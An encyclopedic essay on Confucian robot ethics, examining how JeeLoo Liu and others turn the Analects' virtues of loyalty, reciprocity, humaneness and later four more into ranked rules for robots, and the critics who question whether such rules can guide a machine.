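# Confucian robot ethics: loyalty, reciprocity and humaneness as rules for machines

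## The Confucian virtues and the search for machine morality

Confucian robot ethics is a small field within machine ethics, the study of how to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Its proponents take virtues from the Analects, the collection of sayings and conversations attributed to Confucius (551–479 BC), and ask what a robot must do to act on them. JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, made the best-known proposal in 2017, when she turned three of these virtues into numbered rules for robots. *Confucian Robot Ethics*, a 2019 paper by Zhu, Williams and Wen at the Colorado School of Mines, proposes a version that starts from the social roles robots play.

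### Three virtues in the Analects

The Analects is a collection of short dialogues, anecdotes and remarks, with no continuous argument. Compilers assembled it in several versions long after Confucius died, according to a 2011 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Scholars cite it by book and section, so 4.15 is the fifteenth section of book four. A later entry in the same encyclopedia describes Confucius's philosophy as "historically underdetermined", meaning that readers can draw several coherent doctrines from the same early sources. Anyone who derives rules for robots from the text is therefore choosing one reading among several.

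In *Analects* 4.15, Confucius tells his disciple Zengzi that a single thread runs through his Way, his teaching about how to live. After Confucius leaves, the other disciples ask what he meant, and Zengzi answers that the master's Way is *zhong* and *shu* and nothing more. According to the glosses in Stanford University's *Lún Yŭ 論語 The Analects*, the Chinese word for the threading can also mean a string for holding coins. This suggests many separate teachings on one cord. Although Zengzi, not Confucius, names the two virtues here, Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, gives his answer as the reason for choosing them as the first two virtues for a robot.

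Translators usually render *zhong* as "loyalty". Sung, in *Zhong in the Analects with Insights into Loyalty*, warns that the English word suggests blind submission and favouritism, which obscures why Confucius valued the trait. Some passages support her. Confucius wants ministers to serve their ruler with *zhong* (3.19), but he also connects it with offering the ruler counsel (14.7). He credits *zhong* to Ziwen, a prime minister who lost his office three times without resentment and each time reported his old policies to his successor (5.19). Ziwen remained faithful to the office even after he had lost it. Liu reads *zhong* as faithfulness to the duties of one's role, a definition that does not include devotion to a superior.

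In 15.24 Confucius offers *shu*, or reciprocity, as a word that can guide a person's conduct for a whole life, and explains it as "Do not impose on others what you would not wish for yourself." The disciple Zigong professes much the same aim in 5.12. Readers often call *shu* the negative Golden Rule because it concerns what not to do, while the Christian version concerns what to do. Liu used to translate *shu* as "empathy" and now prefers "reciprocity".

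*Ren*, or humaneness, is the central Confucian virtue and the hardest to define. Liu translates it as "humanity" and cites a count by the translator Peimin Ni, who found that the word occurs 109 times in the *Analects* and that 58 of the book's 499 sections deal with it. The historian Sarah Schneewind explains that *ren* originally referred to proper relations among aristocrats, but the noble person of the *Analects* shows it to everyone.

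Confucius gives different students different accounts of *ren*, or humaneness. He tells one that it is to love people (12.22), and Yan Hui, his best student, that it is to restrain oneself until one's conduct agrees with *li*, the inherited norms of ritual and propriety (12.1). Elsewhere he lists respectfulness, leniency, trustworthiness, diligence and beneficence (17.6). Liu finds the most definite account in 6.30, where humane people who want to be established help others to be established, and seek success for others as they do for themselves. She combines this with 12.16, where the superior person brings out what is good in others and does not encourage what is bad, and so reads *ren* as helping others to become better people. An engineer who started from 12.1 instead would build a robot that observes ritual and propriety, and one who started from 12.22 would first have to decide whether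 a machine can love. The standard is high in every case, since Confucius thought that even Yan Hui could hold to *ren* for three months at most (6.7).

Zhu and colleagues read the same text differently. They draw on Confucian role ethics, a recent interpretation by the philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont in which duties come from a person's roles and relationships. In their example, a father learns the virtues of a good father by dealing with his daughter, and could not learn them from a book instead. People develop virtues in such relationships and express them by practicing *li*. Liu, by contrast, treats Confucian ethics as a virtue ethics, a theory about the character of the person who acts. Both approaches emphasize roles, but for different reasons.

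### Artificial moral agents and how to build them

An artificial moral agent is a machine that chooses and justifies its actions by moral principles built into it or learned by it, whether or not it has a mind. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) describe the engineering task as getting machines to act "as if they were moral agents", and they put off the question of whether a machine could be a genuine one, with free will and intentions. They disagree with one another about whether a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. Wallach and Allen later called the modest goal "functional morality". By their account, quoted in *Moral Machines* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), an agent has functional morality if it regulates its behaviour in light of the harms it may cause and the duties it may neglect. Liu asks for no more than this when she says that Confucian codes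 would make a robot a moral agent, "albeit artificial".

One reason to want such a machine is that ordinary product safety covers a robot that short-circuits and starts a fire, but is less help when a robot meets a situation its makers never foresaw. Allen and colleagues think such situations are unavoidable, because hundreds of engineers work on separate modules and perhaps nobody understands how the whole will behave. Their everyday example is a credit card company's computer that blocked Colin Allen's card at a petrol station almost 2,000 miles from his home. A phone call fixed the problem, but the harm would be much more serious if an automated medical system refused someone a life-saving operation. They also ask whether a multipurpose robot should rush to help a stranger when this delays its owner's tasks, a question to which an ethics of roles is very relevant.

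*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) distinguished three ways to build artificial moral agents. In top-down design, engineers start with an ethical theory, work out what information and procedures a computer would need to apply it, and design subsystems to match. The machine then deduces the right action in each new situation from the general principle. In bottom-up design, the machine tries out courses of action, receives rewards for the ones its designers approve of, and gradually develops its own moral code, somewhat as a child does, without being given explicit principles. Hybrid design combines the two.

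Each of the pure approaches has a known weakness. Any action has endless consequences, so a top-down machine that had to weigh them all would never finish, and Allen and colleagues add that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none. They also observe that upbringing does not reliably produce moral human beings, which gives little reason to expect learning to work better in machines. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach complained that learning algorithms were far from matching even very young children. The worry about upbringing, unlike this complaint, does not depend on the state of the technology.

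People seem to use both methods. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Colin Allen pointed out that people can ask some moral questions before they act, but often have to return to them afterwards and adjust how they will respond next time. Liu also proposes a hybrid. Her robot would start with a few fixed traits, its "virtues", and a large databank of what virtuous people have done, and would learn from there. She does not discuss the algorithms, and she calls her critique of rival designs largely conceptual.

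The most famous top-down design comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the 1942 story "Runaround" and later placed a further law, the Zeroth, above them. From the highest priority to the lowest, they are:

- Zeroth Law: a robot "may not harm humanity, or, by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm".
- First Law: a robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
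- Second Law: a robot "must obey the orders given it by human beings", except for orders that conflict with the First Law.
- Third Law: a robot "must protect its own existence", as long as this conflicts with neither the First Law nor the Second.

The ranking settles conflicts between the laws. A robot must refuse an order to injure someone, since the First Law outranks the Second, and it must walk into a fire if a person tells it to, since obedience outranks self-preservation. The Zeroth Law places humanity as a whole above any individual human.

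### Why the proposals turned to Confucius

Most philosophers who wanted to give machines a morality looked to Kant or to utilitarianism. Liu tests both on the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge variant, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley, and most would not push the man.

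Kant's ethics seems to suit robots because it gives no moral worth to sympathy or inclination, which robots lack. Liu considers two of his principles. The first forbids treating people merely as means, which clearly rules out a robot pushing the man. The second allows a person to act only on a maxim, a personal principle, that could become a law for everyone. Liu argues that this principle would leave a robot at the lever unable to act, because people can quickly intuit which principles could hold for everyone, but a robot would need a huge databank of what would happen if every other robot did the same. Part of this problem comes from Liu's restatement of Kant, which has the robot test the action it is considering instead of the maxim behind it. She accepts that this makes the robot a consequentialist, an agent that judges acts by their results. A Kantian could reply that the original test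 is whether a principle is consistent, which requires no forecast of results.

Liu also adopts an objection from the philosopher Ryan Tonkens. For Kant, moral agents make their own laws and others must respect them as ends in themselves, but robots obey their programmers. Building a Kantian agent and putting it to work therefore uses an agent merely as a means, so its makers violate the ethics they install. The argument has force only if the machine really is an agent. If it merely acts like one, nobody is wronged, though it is then hard to see what makes the machine Kantian.

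A utilitarian robot would choose whatever brings the most benefit, or prevents the most harm, for everyone involved. Liu argues against such robots by citing a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. Participants agreed that the most moral self-driving car is one that sacrifices its own passengers to save a greater number of people, but said they would rather have a car that protected them. The researchers feared that regulation in favour of the utilitarian car could delay a safer technology and so lead to more deaths. Liu concludes that the public would resist utilitarian robots generally, which is a large generalization from a study of cars that might kill their buyers. She also argues, independently of the study, that people never follow utility completely because affection and self-interest hold them back. A machine has neither restraint, so it could do enormous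 damage whenever it calculated that the benefits outweighed the harm.

Zhu and colleagues raise a different objection. Following the philosopher Shannon Vallor, they argue that rule-based theories are poorly suited to new technologies, whose uses keep changing and vary between settings. They also think that Western ethicists have concentrated on defining the good, while Confucian thinkers asked how to become good. This leads them to ask how working with a robot every day shapes a person's character, a design question that Kantian and utilitarian engineers had little reason to ask.

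Zhu and colleagues quote the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who warns that an ethics of robotics drawn only from the West will not always apply elsewhere, and who thinks it also misses other ways of looking at technology. They add a practical reason to look beyond Western philosophy, which is that China, Japan, Korea and Singapore are important in the robotics market. Western neglect of other traditions seems to have continued. In *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, Di Toro (2026) finds that Chinese scholars of AI ethics refer to Western philosophy very often, while European and North American authors show very little interest in Confucianism or other non-Western traditions. She gives no figures for the Western authors, but she found 151 articles on AI ethics in China's main academic database for the first half of 2025 alone.

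Liu argues that a designer who wants robots to have virtues should prefer Confucius to Aristotle because Confucian ethics aims to cultivate people who are morally better than most. We cannot manufacture superior human beings, she says, but we can decide what robots are like, and we should want them to be better than we are. This is not her strongest argument, because Aristotle's virtuous person is also morally better than the average citizen.

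### Who proposed what, and when

Liu presented "Confucian Robotic Ethics" in 2017 at a conference at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University on the relevance of the classics to modern life. Zhu and colleagues reproduce its three rules, one each for *zhong*, *shu* and *ren*. A Chinese translation appeared in the journal *Thought and Culture* in 2018, according to the publication list in *JeeLoo Liu, Ph. D* (California State University, Fullerton). In 2019 she won an Andrew Carnegie fellowship for a project of almost the same name, according to *JeeLoo Liu* (Carnegie Corporation of New York).

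Over the next few years she wrote about emotion in the design of social robots and about Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC. A paper on care robots followed in 2023. It proposes a human-in-the-loop design, in which human judgments keep correcting or guiding what the machine learns. Her chapter in a Globethics volume on data ethics, published the same year, expands the original three rules to seven, adding rules for trustworthiness, righteousness, humility and respectfulness.

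Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and Ruchen Wen presented their paper at a computer ethics conference in May 2019. They welcomed Liu's three rules as a good fit with the main elements of Confucian ethics. By then they had also begun to study how human participants perceive a robot that refuses an improper command by appealing to its role.

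## How virtues from the Analects became robot rules

Liu turned virtues into rules in three steps. She collected the passages in which Confucius discusses a virtue, settled on a definition that fits them, and rewrote the definition as a sentence about what a robot must do. For loyalty, she reused the definition from her 2006 introduction to Chinese philosophy, "doing what one is supposed to do". In 2017 she rewrote it as "A robot must first and foremost fulfil its assigned role."

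### Three rules, then seven

Liu explains her choice of virtues only briefly. To loyalty and reciprocity, the two that Zengzi named, she adds humaneness as the overarching virtue of the whole tradition, which Confucius and his follower Mencius both stressed and the neo-Confucians later developed. But Zengzi's answer fits poorly with a set of three because it leaves no room for another virtue. One could treat humaneness as the goal and the other two as the way to reach it, but Liu does not argue this.

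The 2023 chapter keeps the wording of the three original rules and adds four between reciprocity and humaneness, so the humaneness rule moves from CR3 to CR7.

| Rule | Number in 2017 | Number in 2023 | Virtue | Main passages | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role rule | CR1 | CR1 | Loyalty (*zhong*) | 3.19, 4.15, 5.19, 14.7 | Fulfil its assigned role "first and foremost" |
| Reciprocity rule | CR2 | CR2 | Reciprocity (*shu*) | 5.12, 15.24 | Avoid acts that cause people the greatest displeasure, or what they least prefer, when it has other options |
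| Trustworthiness rule | none | CR3 | Trustworthiness (*xin*) | 1.13, 9.25, 12.10 | Always speak and act in a trustworthy way |
| Righteousness rule | none | CR4 | Righteousness (*yi*) | 4.10, 4.16 | Assess the situation flexibly and make the most appropriate decision |
| Humility rule | none | CR5 | Humility (*gong*) | 13.19, 16.10 | Always be humble in demeanour and speech |
| Respectfulness rule | none | CR6 | Respectfulness (*jing*) | 13.19, 16.10 | Respect its task and the person it is talking to |
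| Humaneness rule | CR3 | CR7 | Humaneness (*ren*) | 6.30, 12.16 | Help people who pursue moral improvement, unless this violates CR1 and CR2; refuse to help with projects that bring out people's evil qualities or produce immorality |

The longer list draws a good deal on Mencius, whose four cardinal virtues were humaneness, righteousness, propriety and wisdom. Liu's additions cover righteousness directly, and propriety through humility and respectfulness, which Mencius thought people naturally tend towards. She includes no separate rule for wisdom, but she calls righteousness an intellectual virtue because it depends on cognition and judgment, so perhaps she thinks it covers wisdom too.

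The most conspicuous absence is filial piety, the devotion of children to their parents, which Liu leaves out on purpose even though family is at the centre of Confucian ethics. She argues that filial piety grows out of the natural human family, that a robot does not belong to such a family even if a household adopts it, and that the rules already include the attitudes that make up filial piety, such as loyalty and respectfulness. She also thinks that a robot devoted to its designer as if to a parent could be a great danger to society. This seems her strongest reason, because a robot that put its maker above everyone else could become its maker's private weapon. But leaving out filial piety narrows what "role" can mean. Confucian role ethics starts from ties between particular people, such as a father and his daughter, whereas a role for Liu's robot is a job it could do for anyone, such as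 driving a car or looking after patients.

### The four added rules

Liu wants the trustworthiness rule as a safeguard, since people must be able to rely on robots to do their tasks and not to deceive them. She contrasts it with a rule a Kantian might write, that a robot must never lie and must always give truthful answers. An engineer could check a robot against the Kantian rule by comparing each of its statements with the information it has stored as true. Under the trustworthiness rule, the robot is instead guided by what trustworthy people do, and Liu thinks lying is sometimes more virtuous.

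Liu gives no example, but one might be a widower with dementia who asks his care robot when his wife will be home. Under the Kantian rule, the robot has to tell him she is dead every time he asks, because a duty always to answer truthfully also prevents it from changing the subject. Under the trustworthiness rule, it can do what a good nurse would do, provided it has learned what that is. But people who know that a robot will lie to them when it judges lying to be virtuous can no longer trust it when the truth is painful, for example about a diagnosis. The rule therefore loses some of the protection against deception that Liu introduced it to provide. She also accepts that collecting examples of trustworthy behaviour in many contexts would be "a daunting task".

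Righteousness, or *yi*, means doing the right thing in the right context. In 4.16 Confucius contrasts superior people, who think about righteousness, with petty people, who think about profit, and in 4.10 he says the superior person is not absolutely for or against anything. Liu points out that *yi* sounds the same as a Chinese word for appropriateness. Righteousness gives her the most general of the seven rules, and she uses it to explain how a robot can have rules without following them blindly.

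The humility rule covers a robot's general manner, while the respectfulness rule covers how it treats particular tasks and people. The two rules differ only slightly, and both rest partly on *Analects* 13.19, which Liu quotes in two translations, one rendering *gong* as "humility" and the other as "respectfulness". She wants the two rules to produce robots that do not swear and are never flippant, insolent, dismissive or defiant.

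Liu's two rules about manners are probably the easiest of the added rules to build, because restrictions on vocabulary and tone can achieve much of what they require. But they cause trouble when a robot should refuse a request, such as to help with a crime, because refusing means defying someone. To deal with this, Zhu and colleagues draw on Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who distinguish the standing norms of conversation, such as being polite or informative, from ulterior motives, such as being a good companion, and think that ulterior motives often take precedence. A robot built on this principle could be blunt with someone for that person's own good. Liu gives no such ordering for her rules about manners.

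### Which rule comes first

Liu only partly specifies which of her seven rules takes priority when two conflict. The role rule comes first. She writes "first and foremost" into it, and she adds in her conclusion that a robot's primary duty is its role, so none of its other decisions may violate this duty.

Liu defends the ranking mainly on grounds of safety. She argues that designers should restrict artificial intelligence to specific roles because it has a "potential superpower". For support she cites a text other than the *Analects*, the *Zuozhuan*, an early historical chronicle in which Confucius ranks guarding one's post above guarding the Way. In the *Analects* humaneness has a better claim to first place, and Liu calls it "the most essential feature that we want to build into our robots". Yet her humaneness rule comes last, and other rules can override half of it. The order reflects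 her view of how to keep a powerful machine safe more than any ranking in the *Analects*.

The reciprocity rule is worded more weakly than the other six, which use "must". A robot "should not" do what people would least want, and this prohibition applies only "when other options are available".

The humaneness rule requires a robot to help people who are trying to improve morally, unless this would violate the role rule and the reciprocity rule. Read literally, the "and" means the robot is exempt only when helping would violate both rules. Liu presumably means that violating either is enough, but a programmer would need to confirm this with her. The humaneness rule also requires the robot to refuse to help with wrongdoing, and this duty has no exceptions.

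Liu does not state how the four rules she added rank against the others. When she added them, she left the exception in the humaneness rule unchanged, so that rule would not stop a robot from helping a gambler reform by lying to him about when the casino opens. The rules' numbers cannot be read as ranks either, because a robot's duty to be humble (CR5) would then outrank its duty to refuse to assist a crime (CR7). Analects 1.13, which Liu quotes, could have supplied part of the missing order. In it, a disciple of Confucius teaches that trustworthiness must accord with righteousness, which suggests that the righteousness rule should override the trustworthiness rule. Liu cites the passage only as evidence that righteousness is a core virtue.

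Suppose a company uses an interpreter robot in a negotiation. The company's owner tells a supplier, through the robot, that a rival has offered a lower price, but the robot heard him admit earlier that there is no rival. The role rule requires the robot to translate the sentence, because an interpreter must faithfully translate whatever each side says. The second half of the humaneness rule requires it to refuse, because translating would help the owner cheat. Liu's statement that no other decision may violate the robot's role favours translating. But she wrote an exception into the duty to help and none into the duty to refuse, which favours refusing.

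Liu could reply that a social role is also "a moral assignment", so no real role includes helping with fraud. This would work for a bookkeeping robot whose employer wants false accounts, since a bookkeeper has a duty to keep honest ones, but less well for an interpreter, who has a duty to add nothing and leave nothing out. The added rules do not help much, because the robot could be trustworthy towards either its owner or the supplier, and the righteousness rule requires only that it choose whichever is more appropriate.

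In a post about a follow-up project, Liu writes that she first needs to understand which virtue people consider more important when two conflict, such as loyalty and humaneness, honesty and loyalty, or obedience and righteousness. Asking people is a good way to find out which robots the public would accept, but it is a strange way to rank Confucian virtues, because Liu chose Confucian ethics for its aim of making people morally better than most, and a survey can only measure what most people think.

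### Can virtues become rules?

Liu herself concedes that Confucian ethics "is not a form of rule-governed normative ethics" and that extracting rules from the *Analects* requires "a liberal interpretation". Her critics doubt that the resulting rules are still Confucian.

One of them is Wu Tongli, who responded in the Chinese journal *Wen Shi Zhe* in 2020, two years after the three-rule version appeared in Chinese. Hou (侯, 2022) summarises his argument in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese survey of Chinese research on AI ethics. Wu calls Liu's position an "ideal rule-ism", the belief that someone can design a universal and rational system of rules for every moral situation, and that a robot will avoid moral danger as long as it applies this system strictly. According to Wu, people who believe this think machines are well suited to such a system because they have no emotions or interests to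 interfere with it, so regulating AI with something like a textbook seems natural. He also thinks this position assumes that only humans can be moral subjects who bear responsibility. Wu himself thinks that an AI that judges situations independently and adjusts its rules has real autonomy, and that we should recognise it as a moral subject.

Wu's criticism applies better to Liu's three rules of 2017 than to her seven of 2023. By 2023 Liu was writing that "there is no universal principle that applies in all situations", which comes close to denying that a complete system of rules is possible, and she calls her own list rudimentary. She still hopes that rules will keep robots safe. For instance, she expects the reciprocity rule to protect us from machines that sacrifice people for a greater good, which it can do only if the robot follows it. Wu's alternative is also incomplete, because a machine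 that adjusts its rules needs a standard for telling good adjustments from bad ones, and calling the machine autonomous does not provide one.

Wu also thinks Liu misreads the virtues. In his view, loyalty, reciprocity and humaneness all concern a changing relationship between an individual and a community, and require people to adapt their actions to the context. He complains that Liu reduces loyalty to keeping to a role, reciprocity to a list of forbidden acts, and humaneness to refusing to help with evil and asking permission before doing good.

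Part of this complaint is mistaken. Liu defined loyalty in terms of roles in 2006, when she was writing about humans, so she did not distort the virtue to fit a machine. Defining loyalty by role also leaves room for some context, because a nurse's duties depend on the patient and the ward. Wu's objection is stronger for humaneness. In Analects 6.30, humane people help others to succeed because they know what it is to want success. Liu's robot wants nothing. She also specifies that it helps only when someone explicitly requests or commands it, and we would hardly call a person humane who helped only then.

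Wu's third objection is to the way Liu argues. She compares Asimov's laws, Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and Confucian ethics by their answers to the trolley problem and its footbridge variant, and concludes that the Confucian model is superior. She also uses a similar case, in which a self-driving car could save other people by sacrificing its driver. Wu replies that such simplified cases may leave out important factors. For example, a car might give priority to a child or a pregnant woman on the road over its passengers, and Liu's principle that the car protects its passengers does not allow for this.

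Simplified dilemmas have a use in engineering. Sui and Grève, in *A Confucian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that any moral algorithm for such vehicles must provide a practical solution to trolley-type problems, where every possible action causes damage, injury or death. If a car may end up in such a situation, its designers have to decide in advance what it will do. But Liu uses the dilemmas to rank whole ethical theories, and Wu's objection seems right about the method as well as the details, because Wu's own example is a trolley case with a few facts added, and those facts may be enough to change our verdict.

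### Is "Confucian AI" a contradiction?

In *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, Bongrae Seok (2024), a philosopher at Alvernia University, considers a more basic worry. Confucius says in *Analects* 2.12 that the *junzi*, the gentleman or superior person, is not a vessel. Seok explains that a vessel is a confined and limited tool, and that Confucian virtue is not a rule of conduct that someone can program. If AI is only a vessel, then "Confucian AI" is an oxymoron. People also cultivate Confucian virtues through their relationships, by playing particular roles, and it is hard to see how a program could have relationships or a character to cultivate.

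Line 2.12 of the *Analects*, which says that a *junzi* (superior person) is not a vessel, is particularly awkward for Liu. She wants each robot to have a specific role and warns against trying to build a "universal robot". A robot that does only its own job is very close to a vessel, so the rule she puts first makes the machine less like a *junzi*. She can answer that she only wants the machine to act well and that it need not be a superior person. But she also wants robots to be morally better than we are, and doing one job faithfully is not obviously enough for that.

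Seok concludes that Confucian AI is not an oxymoron, as long as engineers do not build it from the top down. He argues that general rules do not always resolve conflicts between duties and cannot deal with exceptional situations. He would prefer to give a system a social role, such as friend, adviser or companion, and let its moral dispositions emerge as it interacts with people. He contrasts this with systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini in 2024, which he says typically treated users generically and anonymously, and followed a universal standard of conduct without necessarily recognising any specific relationship with the user. Seok admits that implementing perfect Confucian virtues in a machine would be very hard, but he thinks engineers could train one to recognise the duties of its role.

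He avoids the contradiction partly by defining "Confucian AI" as a bottom-up approach based on roles and relationships. The approach also needs some top-down direction, because somebody has to give the system its role and decide which duties belong to that role. Otherwise a companion robot might learn to keep a lonely user talking all night, which would not be a virtue just because it emerged from a relationship. Zhu and colleagues have the same difficulty, since engineers who have to write down what a role requires are writing rules again. They recommend role-based design as an alternative to rule-based morality, and then endorse three rules that Liu wrote.

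### Does "choose what is most appropriate" guide a machine?

Liu's best reply to Wu and Seok is that she never proposed using rules alone. Her hybrid design includes a databank of virtuous conduct, which supplies the context that the rules leave out. The righteousness rule is also important to this reply because it lets the robot make exceptions to the other rules. Liu says such a robot would assess situations and "calculate the most appropriate action to take".

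To pick the most appropriate of several actions, a robot needs a measure of appropriateness, which the righteousness rule does not provide by itself. One engineer could build an interpreter robot that always translates its owner's lies, and another could build one that always stops when its owner lies. Both could claim that their robot obeys the rule, and no test would prove either of them wrong. People can get more from the same advice because they have been learning what is appropriate since childhood. Confucius's students could also watch how he behaved and ask him questions.

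Adding the databank makes the rule more definite, so that it means something like "do what virtuous people have done in similar situations". Wang (王) defends an approach of this kind in *情境适应性人工智能道德决策何以可能*, arguing that top-down Kantian and utilitarian algorithms cannot cope with the complexity of real situations. Wang thinks a machine should imitate moral exemplars and acquire practical wisdom from experience, which fits well with some methods of machine learning. A robot could follow this rule, but its guidance would come from whoever chose the exemplars and decided which situations count as similar. A program might treat two negotiations as almost identical even though the speaker in one of them is lying.

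The righteousness rule might only turn the other rules into defaults. A robot would be humble and polite, for example, unless it had to shout at someone to leave a burning building. This is sensible, but Liu needs some of her rules to be more than defaults, because she says that a Confucian robot would never push the man off the footbridge, whatever its role. If the righteousness rule allows exceptions to this, "never" is too strong. Otherwise, the robot is flexible only about less serious things, such as manners and white lies.

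Liu's treatment of the trolley cases suggests that the rule does little. A robot driving the trolley pulls the lever because its role requires it to cause the least harm. A passing robot has no such role, and the reciprocity rule makes it prefer inaction, so it lets the five people die. No robot pushes the man. Liu deduces these answers from general rules, much as a top-down machine would, and never asks which action is the most appropriate.

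Fang Xudong, another Chinese critic, attacked the three-rule version from the opposite direction. In Hou's summary, he argued that if Confucian ethics is supposed to stop robots from acting on their own idea of what is good, designers would have to restrict them to a very low level of intelligence, leaving them mere machines. The righteousness rule partly answers him, because it requires the robot to use judgment. But the more the robot relies on judgment, the harder it is to predict what it will do, and predictability was one of Liu's reasons for giving robots virtues.

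Justification is also a problem. Liu follows the machine ethicists Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who want machines to use moral principles both to choose their actions and to justify them. A robot that says only that its action was the most appropriate one has not justified it. One possible remedy is *meta-value norms*, which the Chinese paper *人工智能价值对齐中的元价值规范探析* proposes for AI in general. The paper argues that bottom-up designs cannot replace top-down ones, and that every specific value or goal is incomplete and open to revision, but that any revision needs the fullest possible reasons. Under such a requirement, the interpreter robot could stop translating only if it explained that it was setting its role aside because the supplier would lose money through a statement the robot knew to be false. People could then dispute that reason, or check whether the robot applied it again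 in the next negotiation.

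## Loyalty as fulfilling an assigned role

The role rule leaves a robot much less room for judgment than the righteousness rule does. Someone assigns the robot a role, such as looking after hospital patients, and that role determines its duties. A carer's duties might include giving out medicine on time and calling a nurse when a patient falls. The robot must leave any decision outside its duties to someone else.

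Liu admits that this rule may sound trivial, since people already build machines for particular tasks, and a dishwasher fulfils its role without any ethics. She is thinking of future machines that can make judgment calls in emergencies their programmers never anticipated. Such a machine might conclude that it could do more good by abandoning its job. A hospital robot, for example, might reason that one dying patient's organs could save four others. Under the role rule, it would keep caring for that patient without first having to find the mistake in its reasoning.

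### Why a robot should keep to its post

Liu finds support for keeping robots out of other people's decisions in *Analects* 8.14, where Confucius advises people not to meddle in the affairs of a post they do not hold. She also quotes the philosopher Kam-por Yu on why guarding one's post might come before guarding the Way. Yu says that the Way is still the higher goal, but that realising it takes many people, each doing their own part. This is a good argument for a division of labour as long as the other people are there, which a robot alone on a ward at night cannot assume.

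Her argument from safety does not depend on Confucius. The "universal robot" she warns against comes from *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", in which robots wipe out almost all of humanity. But a machine with a narrow role can still be powerful. One that runs a country's electricity grid has only one job, yet it could do far more damage than a household robot that cooks and cleans.

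### Loyalty to roles or to people?

Liu argues that people owe loyalty to their roles and not to other people. In support, she cites *Analects* 13.19, where Confucius recommends loyalty in relationships with others, and points out that these others include friends and strangers as well as superiors.

Sung agrees that *zhong* is not obedience, but she reads it as an attitude towards people. The word occurs in sixteen passages of the *Analects*, about a third of which concern speech, and she finds hardly any evidence that *zhong* has to do with action. Zengzi asks himself every day whether he has failed to be *zhong* when planning on someone else's behalf (1.4). In Sung's account, being *zhong* towards people means caring about what is really good for them and giving them carefully considered advice, whether or not they want to hear it. She gives the example of a woman who advises a friend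 not to apply for a job, partly because she wants it herself. This woman has failed to be *zhong* even if the advice turns out to be good and the friend never learns of her motive.

Sung's reading fits 13.19 better. The passage shows that *zhong* is not reserved for superiors, but this does not mean that it is directed at roles, because we have no particular role towards most strangers. Ziwen, the prime minister who briefed his successors, fits either reading. Liu can say that he was faithful to his office, while Sung says that neither appointment nor dismissal affected him because he was thinking about the interests of the state.

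They also disagree about where duties come from. Liu says the role dictates them, while Sung says ethical standards, not the doctor-patient relationship, require a doctor to work in a patient's best medical interest. This matters when someone describes a robot's role badly. A robot carer whose job description omits pain relief has no duty to relieve pain if its duties come from the role, but the description is wrong if they come from ethical standards.

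Sung's version would be harder to build because she thinks *zhong* grows out of a felt concern for others. A robot without feelings could at most give the advice that a *zhong* person would give. Liu's reading is more convenient for engineers because they can write down a role's duties. Wu Tongli's complaint that Liu reduces loyalty to keeping to a role seems fair here, because Liu's rule includes no duty to offer candid counsel, despite *Analects* 14.7. An engineer could add one fairly easily by requiring a robot to warn whoever is in charge when doing its job seems likely to hurt someone.

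### The care robot and the car

Liu gives two cases. A care robot should be loyal to its role of providing health care, so it may not judge that a patient's life is not worth keeping or help with euthanasia, even if the patient wants it. A self-driving car has a duty to drive its driver safely, so it may not sacrifice the driver by hitting a tree, even to prevent a disaster for a school bus or the deaths of several pedestrians.

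The verdict on the care robot seems right but incomplete. Few people would want a machine to decide that someone's life has become worthless. But a robot can also act on a judgment about the worth of a life by continuing treatment. Suppose a competent patient refuses further artificial feeding, and the robot operates the feeding tube. If it continues because its role is to keep patients alive, it has overruled him about his own life. To avoid making the decision itself, it has to follow whoever is entitled to make it, which in many countries is the patient. Liu notes elsewhere in the chapter that people can program health-care robots either to take life-saving measures or to forgo further treatment, so she does not think that caring always means prolonging life.

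Euthanasia is more complicated, because in some countries it is legal and can be part of a doctor's role under strict conditions. An argument that no machine should ever perform it would have to rest on something besides the role, such as the irreversibility of the act or the need for a person to take responsibility for it.

The car case combines two situations that differ morally. In the version Liu describes first, a school bus full of children loses control and heads for a Tesla that cannot stop in time. The Tesla can swerve into the median and risk its driver's life, or let the collision happen. The car did not cause this danger, and its driver could reasonably say that nobody may require him to die for the children. In the version with pedestrians, the car itself may be about to kill them. A chauffeur who drove through a crowd to save his employer could not defend himself by saying that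 this was his job, because we expect drivers to look after other people on the road as well as their passengers.

Liu's trolley driver adds to the difficulty because it has to minimise deaths, while her car protects its occupant. A rule that every driver must protect its own passengers first and then minimise harm to everyone else could make the two consistent, and might even be a good policy for cars. But that rule does not follow from the meaning of "driver", so a robot instructed only to fulfil its role could not determine which people to save.

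### Who writes the job description?

Liu expects robots to come with "specific job descriptions", which suggests that their designers will write those descriptions. A designer could start from what people already expect of someone in a given role. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) study such expectations, which they call relational norms, in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*. They classify relationships by whether people expect them to involve care, exchange, hierarchy or mating. For instance, a parent should care for a child without expecting repayment, but a shopkeeper may charge a hungry customer for food. In earlier work with a sample of Americans, some of these researchers found that relational norms predicted moral judgments better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

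They illustrate why roles matter with a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss his personal life and recommends that he look for help elsewhere. This reply would be a serious failure if the chatbot were a mental health screener in a wellness app, but it may be a sensible way for a maths tutor or a financial adviser to keep the conversation to its purpose.

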